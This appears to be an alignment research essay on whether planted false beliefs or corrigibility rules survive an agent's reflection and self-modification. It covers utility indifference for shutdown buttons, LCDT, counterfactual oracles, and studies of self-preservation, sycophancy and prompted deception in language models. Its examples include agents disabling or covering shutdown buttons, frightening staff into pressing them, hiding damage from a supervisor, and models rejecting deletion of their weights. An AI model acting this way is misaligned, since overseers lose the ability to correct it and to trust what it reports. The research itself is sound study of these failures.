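4. The system may end up saying 555 when someone asks, while it plans with 444.

### Evidence against the sum

Suppose the warehouse's engineers have convinced the robot that 222 + 222 = 555, with a credence of 0.999999. The robot puts two loads of 222 parcels together and counts them. It believes a count will give 444 with probability 0.99 if the true total is 444, and 0.01 if it is 555. Each count of 444 therefore multiplies the odds against the planted sum by 99. The robot's credence in that sum falls to about one half after three such counts and about 1 per cent after four.

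To preserve the sum, the engineers would have to stop the robot from learning from its own counts. This is a serious obstacle for any claim that an agent keeps testing, but not for the belief about the north corridor, because the robot never goes there.

An agent also rarely finds evidence against a false belief that has few consequences. The robot might think the warehouse opened in 1987, when it opened in 1988, and never make a delivery that depends on the date. But such a belief is no use as a safeguard, because a safeguard has to change what the agent does. A designer would do better with a claim like the one about the corridor.

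### Facts connected to the sum

Even if the robot never counts the parcels, it can check the sum against other sums. It knows that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444. Two 222s are the same as four 111s, so 222 + 222 can't be 555.

If the robot accepted both answers, it could prove anything and so justify any stock count. Subtracting 444 from both sides of 444 = 555 gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number *n* gives 0 = *n*, so all numbers would be equal.

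Not every falsehood spreads like this. The theory that adds "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to the usual axioms is false, but it gets every finite calculation right. The claim about the corridor doesn't contradict physics, since some floors do give way, but it is connected to other facts. If the building's records show that the same crew laid every floor on the same day, the robot may wonder why only one is weak.

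Contradictory beliefs also do little harm while an agent uses them separately. In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs in different situations and never drew an absurd conclusion from all three. When he put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

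A person can keep a false belief in a compartment, and an artificial agent presumably could too. Lewis's compartments lasted until something made him think about the street and the railway at once. A robot that only reads out sums might never connect 222 + 222 with anything else. A robot that counts parcels, orders boxes and checks invoices uses the same total in all three jobs, so its compartments would break down much sooner.

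### A guard that protects itself

The engineers could install a component that blocks any revision of the sum. But when the robot runs out of boxes or has too many, it will look for the cause, and if it can inspect its own code, it may trace the problem to this component. So the component must also block its own removal.

This need not lead to an endless series of guards, because one guard can protect both the sum and itself. Whether the robot keeps the guard depends on how it judges it. If the robot is certain of the sum and uses that certainty to judge the removal, it expects that removing the guard would make it wrongly believe 444. It will therefore keep the guard, much as agents approve of their own credences.

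The robot could instead judge the component by its record, as it would judge a scale or a camera. Orders go wrong whenever the component is involved, and the robot may know that other parts whose output doesn't depend on their input are usually faulty. To keep the guard in place, the engineers would have to add a further exception that stops the robot from applying its ordinary standards of reliability to this component, and they would have to protect that exception too.

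Putting the guard in hardware that the robot can't alter would protect the sum only in this robot. If the robot can specify its successor, it might leave out the guard, as the drone does when it orders a replacement with writable memory.

### Falsehoods with a supporting story

A designer may not need a guard if the false claim comes with a story that explains away the evidence against it. Suppose the robot's credence that the corridor is unsafe is 0.9, and it has a floor test that it thinks is right 80 per cent of the time. A "sound" result would normally lower its credence to about 0.69. But if the engineers have also persuaded it that nearby machinery makes the test read "sound" 80 per cent of the time whatever the state of the floor, the result is equally likely either way and its credence stays at 0.9. The robot is still updating correctly, so nothing in its learning process needs to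 be disabled. Synthetic document finetuning also surrounds a claim with supporting detail, but experiments are needed to tell whether a language model comes to believe the claim.

The story adds false claims, and the robot might check any of them. It could try the floor test in another corridor near the same machinery, or when the machinery is off. If a story contains five false claims, and the robot has an independent 10 per cent chance of checking and refuting each one, it has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of refuting at least one. A more detailed story explains more of the evidence but also gives the robot more to check.

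No story can make 222 + 222 = 555 fit with the rest of arithmetic, but a story could change what the robot takes "+" to mean. The engineers might tell it that, on packing forms, "+" means "add the loads and then add 111 spare boxes". The robot would then write 555 and be right, because 222 + 222 + 111 is 555. It would have learned a convention and would hold no false belief about numbers.

### Saying 555 and planning with 444

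The reader who listed the difficulties thought the robot might reach something like this convention by itself. It could conclude that people have an odd habit of wanting a memorised answer to one particular question. It would then give that answer and pass every oral test, but go on packing parcels with correct arithmetic, which is not the behaviour its makers wanted.

A stated belief is what an agent asserts, and a used belief is what it relies on when it chooses. Three robots show how these can come apart:

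| Robot | Answer when asked for the true total | Boxes it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the falsehood | 555 | 555 |
| Only recites the falsehood | 555 | 444 |
| Acts as if the falsehood were true | 444 | 555 |

A robot that gives the false answer in an oral test may only be reciting it, and a robot whose orders fit the false answer may only be acting as if it were true. Training that rewards only the spoken answer gives the robot no reason to change its orders, and reciting is easier to learn than believing because it leaves the rest of the robot's arithmetic unchanged. If training rewards only the orders, the robot might adopt a rule about boxes and keep its beliefs about numbers.

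The distinction also matters less for claims that don't affect what the robot does, such as the claim that the warehouse opened in 1987. For most purposes, it makes no difference whether the robot believes that date or has only memorised it.

### How strong the argument is

Yudkowsky does not say that planting a false belief is impossible, and *AGI Ruin* does not claim that anything in it is impossible in principle. There he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly, and suggests that people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He has said elsewhere that the same textbook would let someone write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

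One reader found this horrifying and tried to describe such a mind. It could never rely on 2 + 2 = 5 in a calculation that mattered, so it would have to reach its results through other sums. It would have to overlook these detours or think them justified, and it would need an answer for every other mind that pointed out the mistake. The reader worried that if this could be stable even in a superintelligence, then a thinker who starts with the wrong self-supporting error has no way to correct it.

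The argument is much stronger as a prediction about training a general learner to be wrong about something it constantly uses than as a proof that no capable agent can keep a planted falsehood. It fails as a proof because agents can keep beliefs in compartments, avoid the evidence or accept a story that discounts it. But a general learner has many ways to discover an error in something it constantly uses, and it gains more as its reasoning improves. Yudkowsky's sum is an extreme case, since few facts have as many connections as a fact of arithmetic. A mistaken recipe for a weapon would lie somewhere between the sum and the corridor. Most of chemistry doesn't depend on any one recipe, but an agent that knows enough chemistry could work out that the recipe would fail.

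### Keeping the model accurate

A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the world model alone and changing how the agent uses it. The third robot in the table knows that the total is 444, so counting the parcels won't surprise it and its sums don't conflict. Only the rule that makes it order 555 boxes has to last.

Evidence can't refute such a rule, but if the robot cares about waste, it might still want to drop the rule because its accurate model shows that following it wastes 111 boxes. The designer therefore has to build the rule into what the agent wants or into how it evaluates its choices. Three proposals do this with claims about whether people will press a button, respond to the agent or read its answer.

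### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference to stop an agent from interfering with its off switch. The aim is an agent that scores outcomes one way before someone presses the switch and another way afterward, without trying to cause or prevent the change. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong and Yudkowsky, examined the proposal in *Corrigibility* (2015), and MIRI returned to the problem in a text reposted in Raemon's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025).

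Suppose the robot gets a utility of 10 from completing its task and 2 from shutting down, and it expects someone to press the button with probability 0.3. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Without a working button it would get 10, so it would disable the button if doing so lost it less than 2.4. If shutting down gave it 12 instead, it would try to get someone to press the button.

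Utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score to remove the difference. Here the correction is 10 − 2 = 8. More generally, let *N* be the score the robot expects if nobody presses the button, *S* its uncorrected score for shutting down and *q* the probability of a press. With the correction, its expected score is

(1 − *q*)*N* + *q*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The probability of a press no longer affects the robot's choices. The robot chooses as if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button, but its world model still contains the true probability. Its forecasts can be accurate because the false assumption affects only its choices.

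The robot no longer resists the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose disabling or repairing the button lowers the robot's utility by 0.1.

| Situation and choice | Score without the correction | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Button works; leave it alone | 7.6 | 10 |
| Button works; disable it | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Button is broken; leave it broken | 10 | 10 |
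| Button is broken; repair it | 7.5 | 9.9 |

The same reasoning applies when the robot builds a successor. If adding a button lowers utility by 0.1, the robot expects 9.9 from a successor with a button and 10 from one without, so it leaves the button out. If adding the button didn't lower utility, the robot would approve of either design. The property would then be reflectively consistent but not stable, and with any loss of utility it isn't even consistent.

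This result depends on what counts as a press. The table assumes that a press is a signal that reaches the robot, so nobody can press a broken button. Suppose instead that a press is a finger on the button, and that continuing to work after a press is worth 0 before the correction. A broken button then gives the robot an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so a repair that subtracts 0.1 is worthwhile. But a cover that kept people's fingers off the button would serve the robot equally well, and the robot would fit one if that subtracted less than the repair.

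An agent without the correction can be better at passing on its shutdown rule to its successors. The MIRI text considers an agent whose single goal is to do well by the working score if nobody has pressed the button, and by the shutdown score if somebody has. It would build successors with the same goal, because it wants them to do well by the shutdown score after the button is pressed. Its flaw is that it also wants to control whether anyone presses the button.

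### When circumstances change

A fixed correction works only while the scores for completing the task and being shut down stay equal. If a conveyor breaks and completing the task is worth only 4, the corrected shutdown score is still 10, so the robot will try to get itself shut down. Raemon reproduces this objection, that balancing the scores works for a moment but the agent's options keep changing.

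The engineers might instead calculate the correction from the robot's whole plan, including what it would do after a setback. Suppose there is an even chance that the conveyor will break. If nobody presses the button, a robot that works normally has an expected score of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. A robot that plans to frighten the staff into pressing the button whenever the conveyor breaks has an expected score of 10 without a press, because no press means the conveyor didn't break. The correction raises its shutdown score to 10 as well, so the frightening plan has an expected score of 10 overall, compared with 7 for the normal plan.

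The MIRI text describes this failure as equivalent to believing that nobody can ever press the button. The robot arranges for every breakdown to lead to a press. Because it acts as if a press were impossible, it also acts as if breakdowns were impossible, even though its factual forecasts could be perfect.

The engineers could remove this motive by calculating the correction at the moment of the press. After a breakdown, the correction would be 4 − 2 = 2, and the robot would get 4 whether or not the staff pressed the button. It would still refuse to give up 0.1 to keep the button working. The engineers could offer a bonus for each working button, but then the robot might build unneeded successors to collect more bonuses.

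MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody found a good solution. According to the text, this does not prove that there is none, and the problem has received far less effort than string theory. The lesson, according to the text, is that selectively damaging an agent's ability to steer towards goals is about as hard as selectively damaging its probabilities. With utility indifference, the agent letting the rule lapse to avoid a small loss is a bigger problem than the agent rebelling against it.

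### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a different rule, "lonely causal decision theory", in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). It works like ordinary causal decision theory, except that it ignores any effect that passes through a decision by another agent, or by the same agent later on. They wanted to rule out deception, which normally works by changing what someone else decides.

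The agent starts with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. When it has to make a decision, it does the following:

1. It finds every path of arrows from its present decision to a decision by another agent or by its later self.
2. It cuts the last arrow in each path.
3. It fills the gap with a forecast based on its prior for what it will do, so its actual choice can't change the forecast.
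4. It picks the action with the best expected result in the altered model.

Suppose the robot wants to keep working, but it has damaged a crate and can either report the damage or hide it. The supervisor will take it off duty with probability 0.9 if it reports the damage and 0.1 if it hides it. Under ordinary causal decision theory, the robot hides the damage. Under LCDT, it first forecasts what the supervisor will do. If its prior gives each option a probability of one half, it expects to be taken off duty with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, whichever option it then chooses. Neither option seems to help it keep working, so it does whichever takes less effort.

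Shimi and Hubinger also wanted bad aims to show up early. A deceptive system behaves well under supervision so that it can misbehave later. An LCDT agent has no reason to wait, because it doesn't believe that behaving well now will affect its overseer. If it is going to misbehave, it should do so in training, where the developers can see it.

The rule makes many ordinary tasks impossible. The robot won't ask a person to open a door, because it acts as if the request had no effect on the person. Shimi and Hubinger therefore recommend LCDT mainly for imitation. An imitator predicts what a person, or an idealised group of advisers, would do and then does the same, so it can succeed without influencing anyone.

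### The contradiction at decision time

An LCDT agent cuts the links from its actions to other people only when it makes a decision. It learns with a full model in which its actions do affect people, so there is no false belief for evidence to correct. The altered copy it uses for decisions can still be inconsistent, as Joe Collman pointed out in the discussion. Suppose the agent burns a kite that someone is flying. It can become 99 per cent certain that the kite no longer exists and remain 80 per cent certain that the person is still flying it, because its action can't change its forecast of the person.

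Hubinger accepted this consequence. The contradiction appears only when the agent makes a decision, and he did not expect it to interfere with learning or with imitating someone. Another defence treats the cut as a preference, so that the agent wants good results but gives no weight to those that come about through other agents. On that reading, the agent makes the same choices but has no false belief, even while deciding.

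Other objections concern where the agent makes its cuts, which depends on the model labelling people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells or mechanical parts, the agent may cut nothing and manipulate the person freely. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold in that case. One reader imagined a capable system concluding that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found useful inputs to "biological neural nets". One author connected this example to the same labelling problem, since the model would have to detect when it was splitting up an agent.

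An agent can also change the results of a person's choice without changing the choice. Suppose a supervisor is about to press button A, and the robot swaps the wires so that A does what B used to do. LCDT doesn't rule out this plan, because the robot's influence on the wiring doesn't pass through the supervisor. In discussion, LCDT's proponents classed this as open misbehaviour, which an overseer could catch because the robot would see no benefit in hiding it.

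### Whether an LCDT agent would keep LCDT

Shimi and Hubinger tested LCDT on problems in which the agent can rewrite its own decision rule. An LCDT agent treats its later decisions as those of another agent, so it cuts the causal links to them and expects no benefit from the change. They assume that it will then choose the option that takes the least effort, which is to do nothing. When a reader suggested that the agent would notice the missing links and put them back, Hubinger replied that it knows about the links but doesn't care about them. To abandon LCDT, it would have to decide by LCDT's own rules that the change was worth making, and under those rules it expects self-modification to have no effect.

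This works only if the cut is complete. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant that cuts the links only after they have passed through one later decision. That small amount of foresight was enough to make the agent modify itself in most of their test problems.

Hubinger's reply shows that the agent has no motive to drop the rule, but not that it has a motive to keep it. Collman's example was an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes that its future self will give the same output whatever it does now. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove the LCDT rule if doing so saved memory. Hubinger answered the deletion example by saying that LCDT is meant to prevent deception, not to make an agent aligned, and that an agent inclined to delete itself would do so in training, where its developers could correct it.

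That answer works less well for a successor, since the agent may not have the opportunity to build one until after training. An agent that builds a successor from scratch also can't keep the rule in place by doing nothing. If including LCDT means a loss of 0.1, the agent sees that loss and no benefit, because it treats the successor's decisions as fixed whichever rule it installs. Even if the agent regarded its successor as mere machinery, it would still ignore whatever the successor did through people, so it would see nothing wrong with a successor that manipulated them. Like the indifferent robot, it would pass on the rule only if doing so meant no greater loss than the alternative.

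### Answering as if nobody will read

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and it answers each one as if nobody will read the answer. This is meant to stop it from choosing answers for their effect on readers. A researcher who works on similar designs commented on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that LCDT breaks the last link in a chain of influence on people's decisions, while a counterfactual oracle can be said to break the first.

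Suppose the warehouse's managers ask an oracle how many lorries will come to dock 4 tomorrow, and the oracle's penalty is the size of its error. If nobody reads the forecast, 60 lorries will come. If the managers read a forecast of 60, they will send some lorries elsewhere and only 40 will come. If they read a forecast of 0, they will close the dock and none will come. An oracle that expects the managers to read its forecast minimizes its penalty by saying 0, because the managers' response will make that forecast correct.

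To prevent this, the engineers install a device that randomly hides the answer on 1 per cent of days, and they score the oracle only on those days. On such a day, a forecast of 60 has no error and a forecast of 0 has an error of 60. The oracle therefore forecasts 60, although it knows that the managers will probably read the forecast and that only 40 lorries will come if they do. The managers have to understand that the forecast is for a day when they don't see it.

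The assumption that nobody reads the oracle's answer is true on days when the answer is hidden, so the engineers can check its answers from those days. Utility indifference allows no such check, because the robot acts as if nobody will press the button, even though people may well press it.

Whether the oracle would give a successor the same rule depends on how far ahead its score extends. If the engineers score each answer separately, later answers don't affect the current score, so the oracle has no preference about which rule its successor follows. It will leave out the usual rule if including it would lower that score at all.

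Suppose instead that the oracle wants the lowest total penalty over all future hidden days, including its successors' penalties. It would then reject a successor that forecasts 0, because that forecast would be wrong by 60 on a hidden day. It would accept a small loss to get a successor that also answers as if nobody were reading. But it would again have a reason to influence its readers. A forecast that persuaded the managers to close the dock permanently would make every later forecast easy, whether or not anyone read it.

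## What reflective stability means for a trained network

Engineers of the robot and the oracle can read the robot's credence in a collapse, the correction in its shutdown score and its updating rule. A trained neural network is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process has adjusted until the network's outputs scored well. None of these numbers is the network's prior, goal or updating rule. A language model, a network that produces text, may answer questions as if it had a prior. Researchers can try to infer one from the answers, but they can't read it directly from the weights.

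Developers also decide what to train a language model on, what instructions to give it and when to replace it. To find out which successors a model would approve, researchers have to ask it or offer it a choice, and the answer may depend on how they word the question.

What counts as a successor may not even be clear. Hao and Ho (2026) point out in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that deleting a saved copy of a model could mean destruction, continuation or no loss at all, depending on whether the model's "I" refers to its weights, the family of models it belongs to or the goal it pursues.

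### Three kinds of stability

For a belief held by a network, "stable" can mean three different things:

- **Stable under its own reasoning.** The belief survives whatever the network works out during a conversation or task.
- **Stable under further training.** The belief survives when developers change the weights.
- **Stable under its own choices.** The belief survives when the network selects training data, rewrites its own instructions or designs a successor.

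Only stability under its own choices resembles Arbital's definition, and a belief can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a language model directs the warehouse robot, and its weights lead it to say that the north corridor is unsafe. During a long planning task, it reads in the building records that the same crew laid every floor and concludes that the corridor is sound. The next morning it starts a new task with no record of that reasoning, and it again says the corridor is unsafe because its weights haven't changed.

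Another model might resist every argument about the corridor and then lose the belief when its developers train it on a month of purchase orders. The orders don't mention the corridor, but training on them changes weights that the belief depends on. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), which is about preserving abilities, not resisting shutdown, reports that models that gained new skills got worse at earlier tasks. Mixing in real data from the earlier tasks reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them. A false belief might fade in the same way, or more slowly if the new data fit it.

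A model could also keep the belief through argument and training but fail to pass it on. If its developers ask it to choose documents for training the next model, it might pick a year of delivery logs because they are accurate and detailed. The robot never used the corridor, so the logs contain no warning about it. An ideal agent would predict what the next model would do and add a warning. A network that doesn't think to check would leave the warning out, and the belief would be lost.

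### Stepping back

In 2024 James Lucassen and three colleagues tried to measure whether reflection might destabilize a language model. Their paper, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, is more about goals than beliefs. They ask whether an AI system's alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intended, must be reflectively stable before people can safely hand research to it.

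They picture an agent's plan as a stack of goals. In the warehouse example, the stack might run from "do what the owner asks" at the top, through "deliver order 12", down to "take the west aisle". Stepping back means dropping one or more lower goals and choosing again from the one above. They propose that an agent should step back exactly when replanning from some point in the stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back earlier wastes time working out the same plan again, while stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent is going to abandon.

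This rule can apply at any level of the stack, including the top. Preference instability means that an agent would change its high-level preferences if it examined them. If the robot would give up "do what the owner asks" on reflection, planning again from the top would change its next action, so under the rule it should step back and reflect. Lucassen and colleagues note that until then, such an agent behaves well because it falsely believes that its current work serves its highest goals, a belief that lasts only until the agent examines it.

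The belief about the corridor is not fragile in this way, because the robot would still avoid the corridor if it planned again from the top using everything it knows. The rule therefore gives it no reason to step back. Getting better at stepping back would remove errors that persist through inattention, but not those that the rest of the agent's world model supports.

### The 2024 tests

Lucassen and colleagues tested stepping back by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4, quadratic equations to solve. They told the models to start by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They then interrupted each solution at regular points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that steps back at the right time should start answering yes just before it switches. GPT-4's answers roughly followed this pattern, and GPT-3.5-turbo's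 did not.

Different wordings of the test question produced quite different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose between them. They also say that they used only equations that don't factor, but two of the equations in their printed examples do. One is 2*x*² − 32*x* + 78 = 0, or 2(*x* − 3)(*x* − 13) = 0. GPT-3.5-turbo found both roots and then recommended a different approach. Switching approaches on an equation like this is a mistake, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can recognise a failing plan.

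The researchers tested preference instability with cards from the game Dominion. They drew six cards at a time and asked each model which card in each pair it would rather have. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers card A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also pointed out cycles and asked, in six different wordings, whether to remove them. GPT-4 always chose to remove the cycle, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

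They conclude that both risk factors increased with scale and capability. The result for preferences is more mixed, because GPT-4 was more willing to fix its inconsistencies but had fewer to begin with. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or may be on the way to resisting correction. A third test, in which models chose among three levers with different average payouts, showed no clear trend with scale. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three versions of GPT-4 was consistently best.

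A preference cycle is also easy to give up, because an agent with contradictory preferences has a reason to change them without any new evidence, just as an agent with incoherent credences does. GPT-4's choice shows that it can recognise such a flaw in a card game when someone points it out, but not that it would give up honesty, or a consistent but false belief, after reflection.

### Later tests of models' own choices

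The online essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* found no other experiments that directly addressed the question as of September 2025. Two studies from 2026 come closer because they let models make choices about their own instructions or replacements.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it and repeat, or declare itself finished. In a third of the 54 runs the model had no assigned aim, and in the others its aim was to make itself happier or better. The two Claude models always declared themselves finished. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs, and one run reached 101 versions after Stroganov extended the usual limit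 of 20. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the rewriting.

These values may have lasted because the weights never changed, so the same network wrote every version of a prompt. The belief about the corridor returns each morning for the same reason. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved. A model that stops rewriting its prompt shows that it sees no reason for another change, which is close to Demski's test for tiling, but it might still accept a different design.

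Hao and Ho changed the weights of five openly available models by training them on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues described what the model was and what would end it, but included no wish to survive. The researchers then asked the models to approve or reject a proposal to end one of these things. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often.

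Training didn't make the models more resistant to change in general. In 14 of 20 comparisons, they became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with. The models trained to identify with their weights approved their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 per cent if the replacement was unrelated. Trained models that were given control over a successor tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

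The results suggest how a false belief could survive a model's choices without the model ever considering that belief, although none of the five ideas was a belief about the outside world. A model that insists on keeping its exact weights also keeps every error stored in them, while a model that cares only about its goal might accept new weights and lose the errors. The evidence is limited to what models chose in described scenarios, where nobody deleted anything and the alternatives did the job equally well.

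### Whether capable systems will examine themselves

The 2025 essay argues that more capable language models will probably reason about their highest goals, because this extends something developers train them to do. Its example is an assistant that works on long tasks. After finishing a step, the assistant asks what the step was for, which leads it back to the user's request. It might then ask why it is following that request. Its training never states its highest goal exactly, so it still has something to learn about what that goal is.

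Training discourages a model from changing goals mid-task, because a model that does so fails the task. According to the essay, this pressure is only strong enough to stop the changes that occur in training. A stronger reason to reconsider that first comes up in deployment could overcome it. The model might also imagine situations far from its training, such as running the world, and reach untested conclusions about how its goals would apply there.

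One reply is that the assistant might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful in the way its makers intended. Another is that developers could train it not to question its highest goals, or monitor its written reasoning. The essay predicts that these measures would delay the problem but not prevent it indefinitely, partly because a system that can analyse every other complex system could probably notice a gap in its thinking about itself.

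Another reply is that people often notice they are looking for their keys in the wrong room, but can spend years on a career without asking whether it serves their aims. If AI systems are similar, they could do useful research without often questioning their highest goals. The comparison is weaker for very hard work, because people's broad life plans rarely fail outright, whereas attempts at difficult research fail all the time, and each failure is a reason to reconsider plans at a higher level. Developers might respond by training a system to notice recent mistakes quickly and mistakes in its higher-level goals slowly, and by restarting it whenever it gets stuck.

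The argument is stronger for beliefs than for goals in one respect, because accurate beliefs help an agent with almost any goal. But an agent usually reflects because it has failed at something, and the belief about the corridor never causes a failed delivery.

Reflection might also make errors harder to remove. The essay suggests that a system which settles on an interpretation of its goals could start protecting that interpretation from change. A mistaken belief about what its makers wanted could then become fixed along with the goals based on it. The direct evidence is slight. In one test conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

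### Sycophancy as a false world model

Xu, Qu and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Traps* (2026) that training itself can keep a false world model in place. They discuss three common faults: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and strategic deception. They claim that these faults result from false world models and are stable, so better rewards would not remove them. Their theory extends Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an agent acts optimally on the least bad of its hypotheses, to cover agents that never settle on one action.

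In their model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. A rater approves of agreement with probability *p*ₛ and of honesty with probability *p*ₕ. The agent assumes that these probabilities add up to 1. If it thinks agreement wins approval with probability *θ*, it must think that honesty does so with probability 1 − *θ*. It therefore can't represent a rater who likes both. If it agrees a fraction *π* of the time, the value of *θ* that best fits its results is

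*θ* = *πp*ₛ + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*ₕ).

The agent prefers to agree when *θ* is above one half.

Suppose the rater approves of agreement 60 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees learns that *θ* is 0.6. Its forecast for agreement is right, but it thinks honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that starts out honest also has no reason to change, because it learns that honesty wins approval 80 per cent of the time and infers that agreement would win approval only 20 per cent of the time.

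| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Agent with the false model | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Is honest | Is honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Keeps doing either one | Is honest |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Alternates | Is honest |

In the last row, each action looks bad when the agent tries it, which makes the other action look good. For the agent with the false model, honesty is the only lasting outcome if raters approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent that knows both rates is honest whenever raters approve of honesty more often than agreement.

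A little exploration wouldn't help the agent in the third row. If it were honest one time in ten, *θ* would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and it would still prefer to agree. Its preference would change only if it were honest more than a quarter of the time.

The model of hallucination uses the same equations, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a truthful answer in place of honesty. Xu and colleagues say themselves that it adds no new theorem. The model of strategic deception concerns risk. Suppose that deceiving someone is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught, while honesty is always worth 10. Deception is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below

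(100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45.

The agent's estimate of its chance of being caught must stay within a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 0.1 and people catch the agent every time, its estimate moves to the maximum, 0.1. It then expects deception to be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so it keeps deceiving people.

All these results follow from the restrictions on what the agent can believe, and Xu and colleagues don't show that a trained network has these restrictions. A network that can represent approval of honesty and approval of agreement separately isn't bound by this false assumption, although it could still get stuck if it never tried being honest. Training also doesn't necessarily depend on what the network believes about raters. A common method samples several answers to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so it can favour honesty even if the network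 doesn't predict approval.

### The phase diagrams

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose between "agree" and "correct". The researchers told it to maximise a user satisfaction score and to look at its record to see what earned rewards. They tried a 10 × 10 grid of reward probabilities. Each run had 50 steps, and at each step the model saw its last ten choices and their scores.

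They plotted the results as phase diagrams, with the reward probabilities for agreement and honesty on the axes and colour showing how often the model agreed by the end of a run. The theory predicts all four regions of the diagrams. The models were reliably honest where only honesty usually earned a reward, and mostly agreed where only agreement did. Where both usually earned a reward, the results varied widely between runs. Where neither did, the models switched between agreement and honesty most often.

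An agent without the false assumption could produce the same pattern. Such an agent might keep separate records for agreement and honesty, remember only its last ten results, and guess that an action missing from its memory earns a reward half the time. It always picks the action that looks better, so it tends to stay with whichever it tried first if both usually earn rewards, and keeps leaving the one it has just found disappointing if neither does. Its problem is that it doesn't explore, and language models often don't either. In the test with three levers, Lucassen and colleagues found that models pulled the same lever every turn until instructed to try the others.

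Xu and colleagues compare the models with an agent that already knows the true reward probabilities, so they can't tell whether a model has a false world model or the right kind of world model with too little data. A better test would be to give a model plenty of results for both actions and check whether it still treats approval of one as evidence against approval of the other.

The deception experiment is even weaker evidence of what the models believed, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. One prompt made the model a hacker who puts the risk of getting caught below 10 per cent and will "rarely update this belief, even after failures". Another made it a cautious researcher who puts the risk above 90 per cent and whose highest priority is safety. The hacker chose deception almost every time, even when it was always caught, while the researcher almost never did, even when there was no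 risk. A third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from its results but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent, and its behaviour fell in between.

These models did roughly what their instructions said. The hacker could see a record of ten failures in a row, so it may have acted as if the risk were low even though its world model represented the risk as high. The cautious researcher also had a goal that ruled out deception, so its estimate of the risk might not have affected its honesty.

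Neither experiment changed the models' weights, so at most they test stability under a model's own reasoning, over 50 steps. They also show how earlier training taught these models to respond to a short record of rewards. To find out whether training made sycophancy stable, researchers would have to train a sycophantic model further with rewards that favour honesty and see whether it changed.

### Designing the agent's priors

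Xu and colleagues propose to fix these faults by designing what an agent can believe, which they call subjective model engineering. In the deception model, the agent is safe if every risk it can believe in is above the threshold at which deception stops being worthwhile. They suggest three ways to achieve this:

- build a separate risk assessor that can't report a risk below a set level;
- include more examples of failure and caution in the training data;
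- find the parts of a network that represent the risk of detection, and remove or fix them.

They tested none of these. The prompts in their experiment stood in for a redesigned agent.

The risk assessor is the most specific proposal, but its designers would have to know how much the agent could gain from deception. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be (1,000 − 10)/(1,000 + 100) = 0.9, and an assessor with a minimum of 0.5 would no longer stop the agent. A minimum close to 1 would cover more cases. But the assessor would have to apply the minimum only to deceptive actions, or the agent would also refuse harmless ones, and the proposal doesn't explain how the assessor would tell them apart.

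Training a network on extra examples of caution could lower its credence that it can deceive safely, but that credence could still rise later, since evidence can overturn even one of 0.999999. Removing the parts of the network that estimate this risk would be more drastic, but the researchers don't identify those parts in any model or show that a network couldn't estimate the risk another way.

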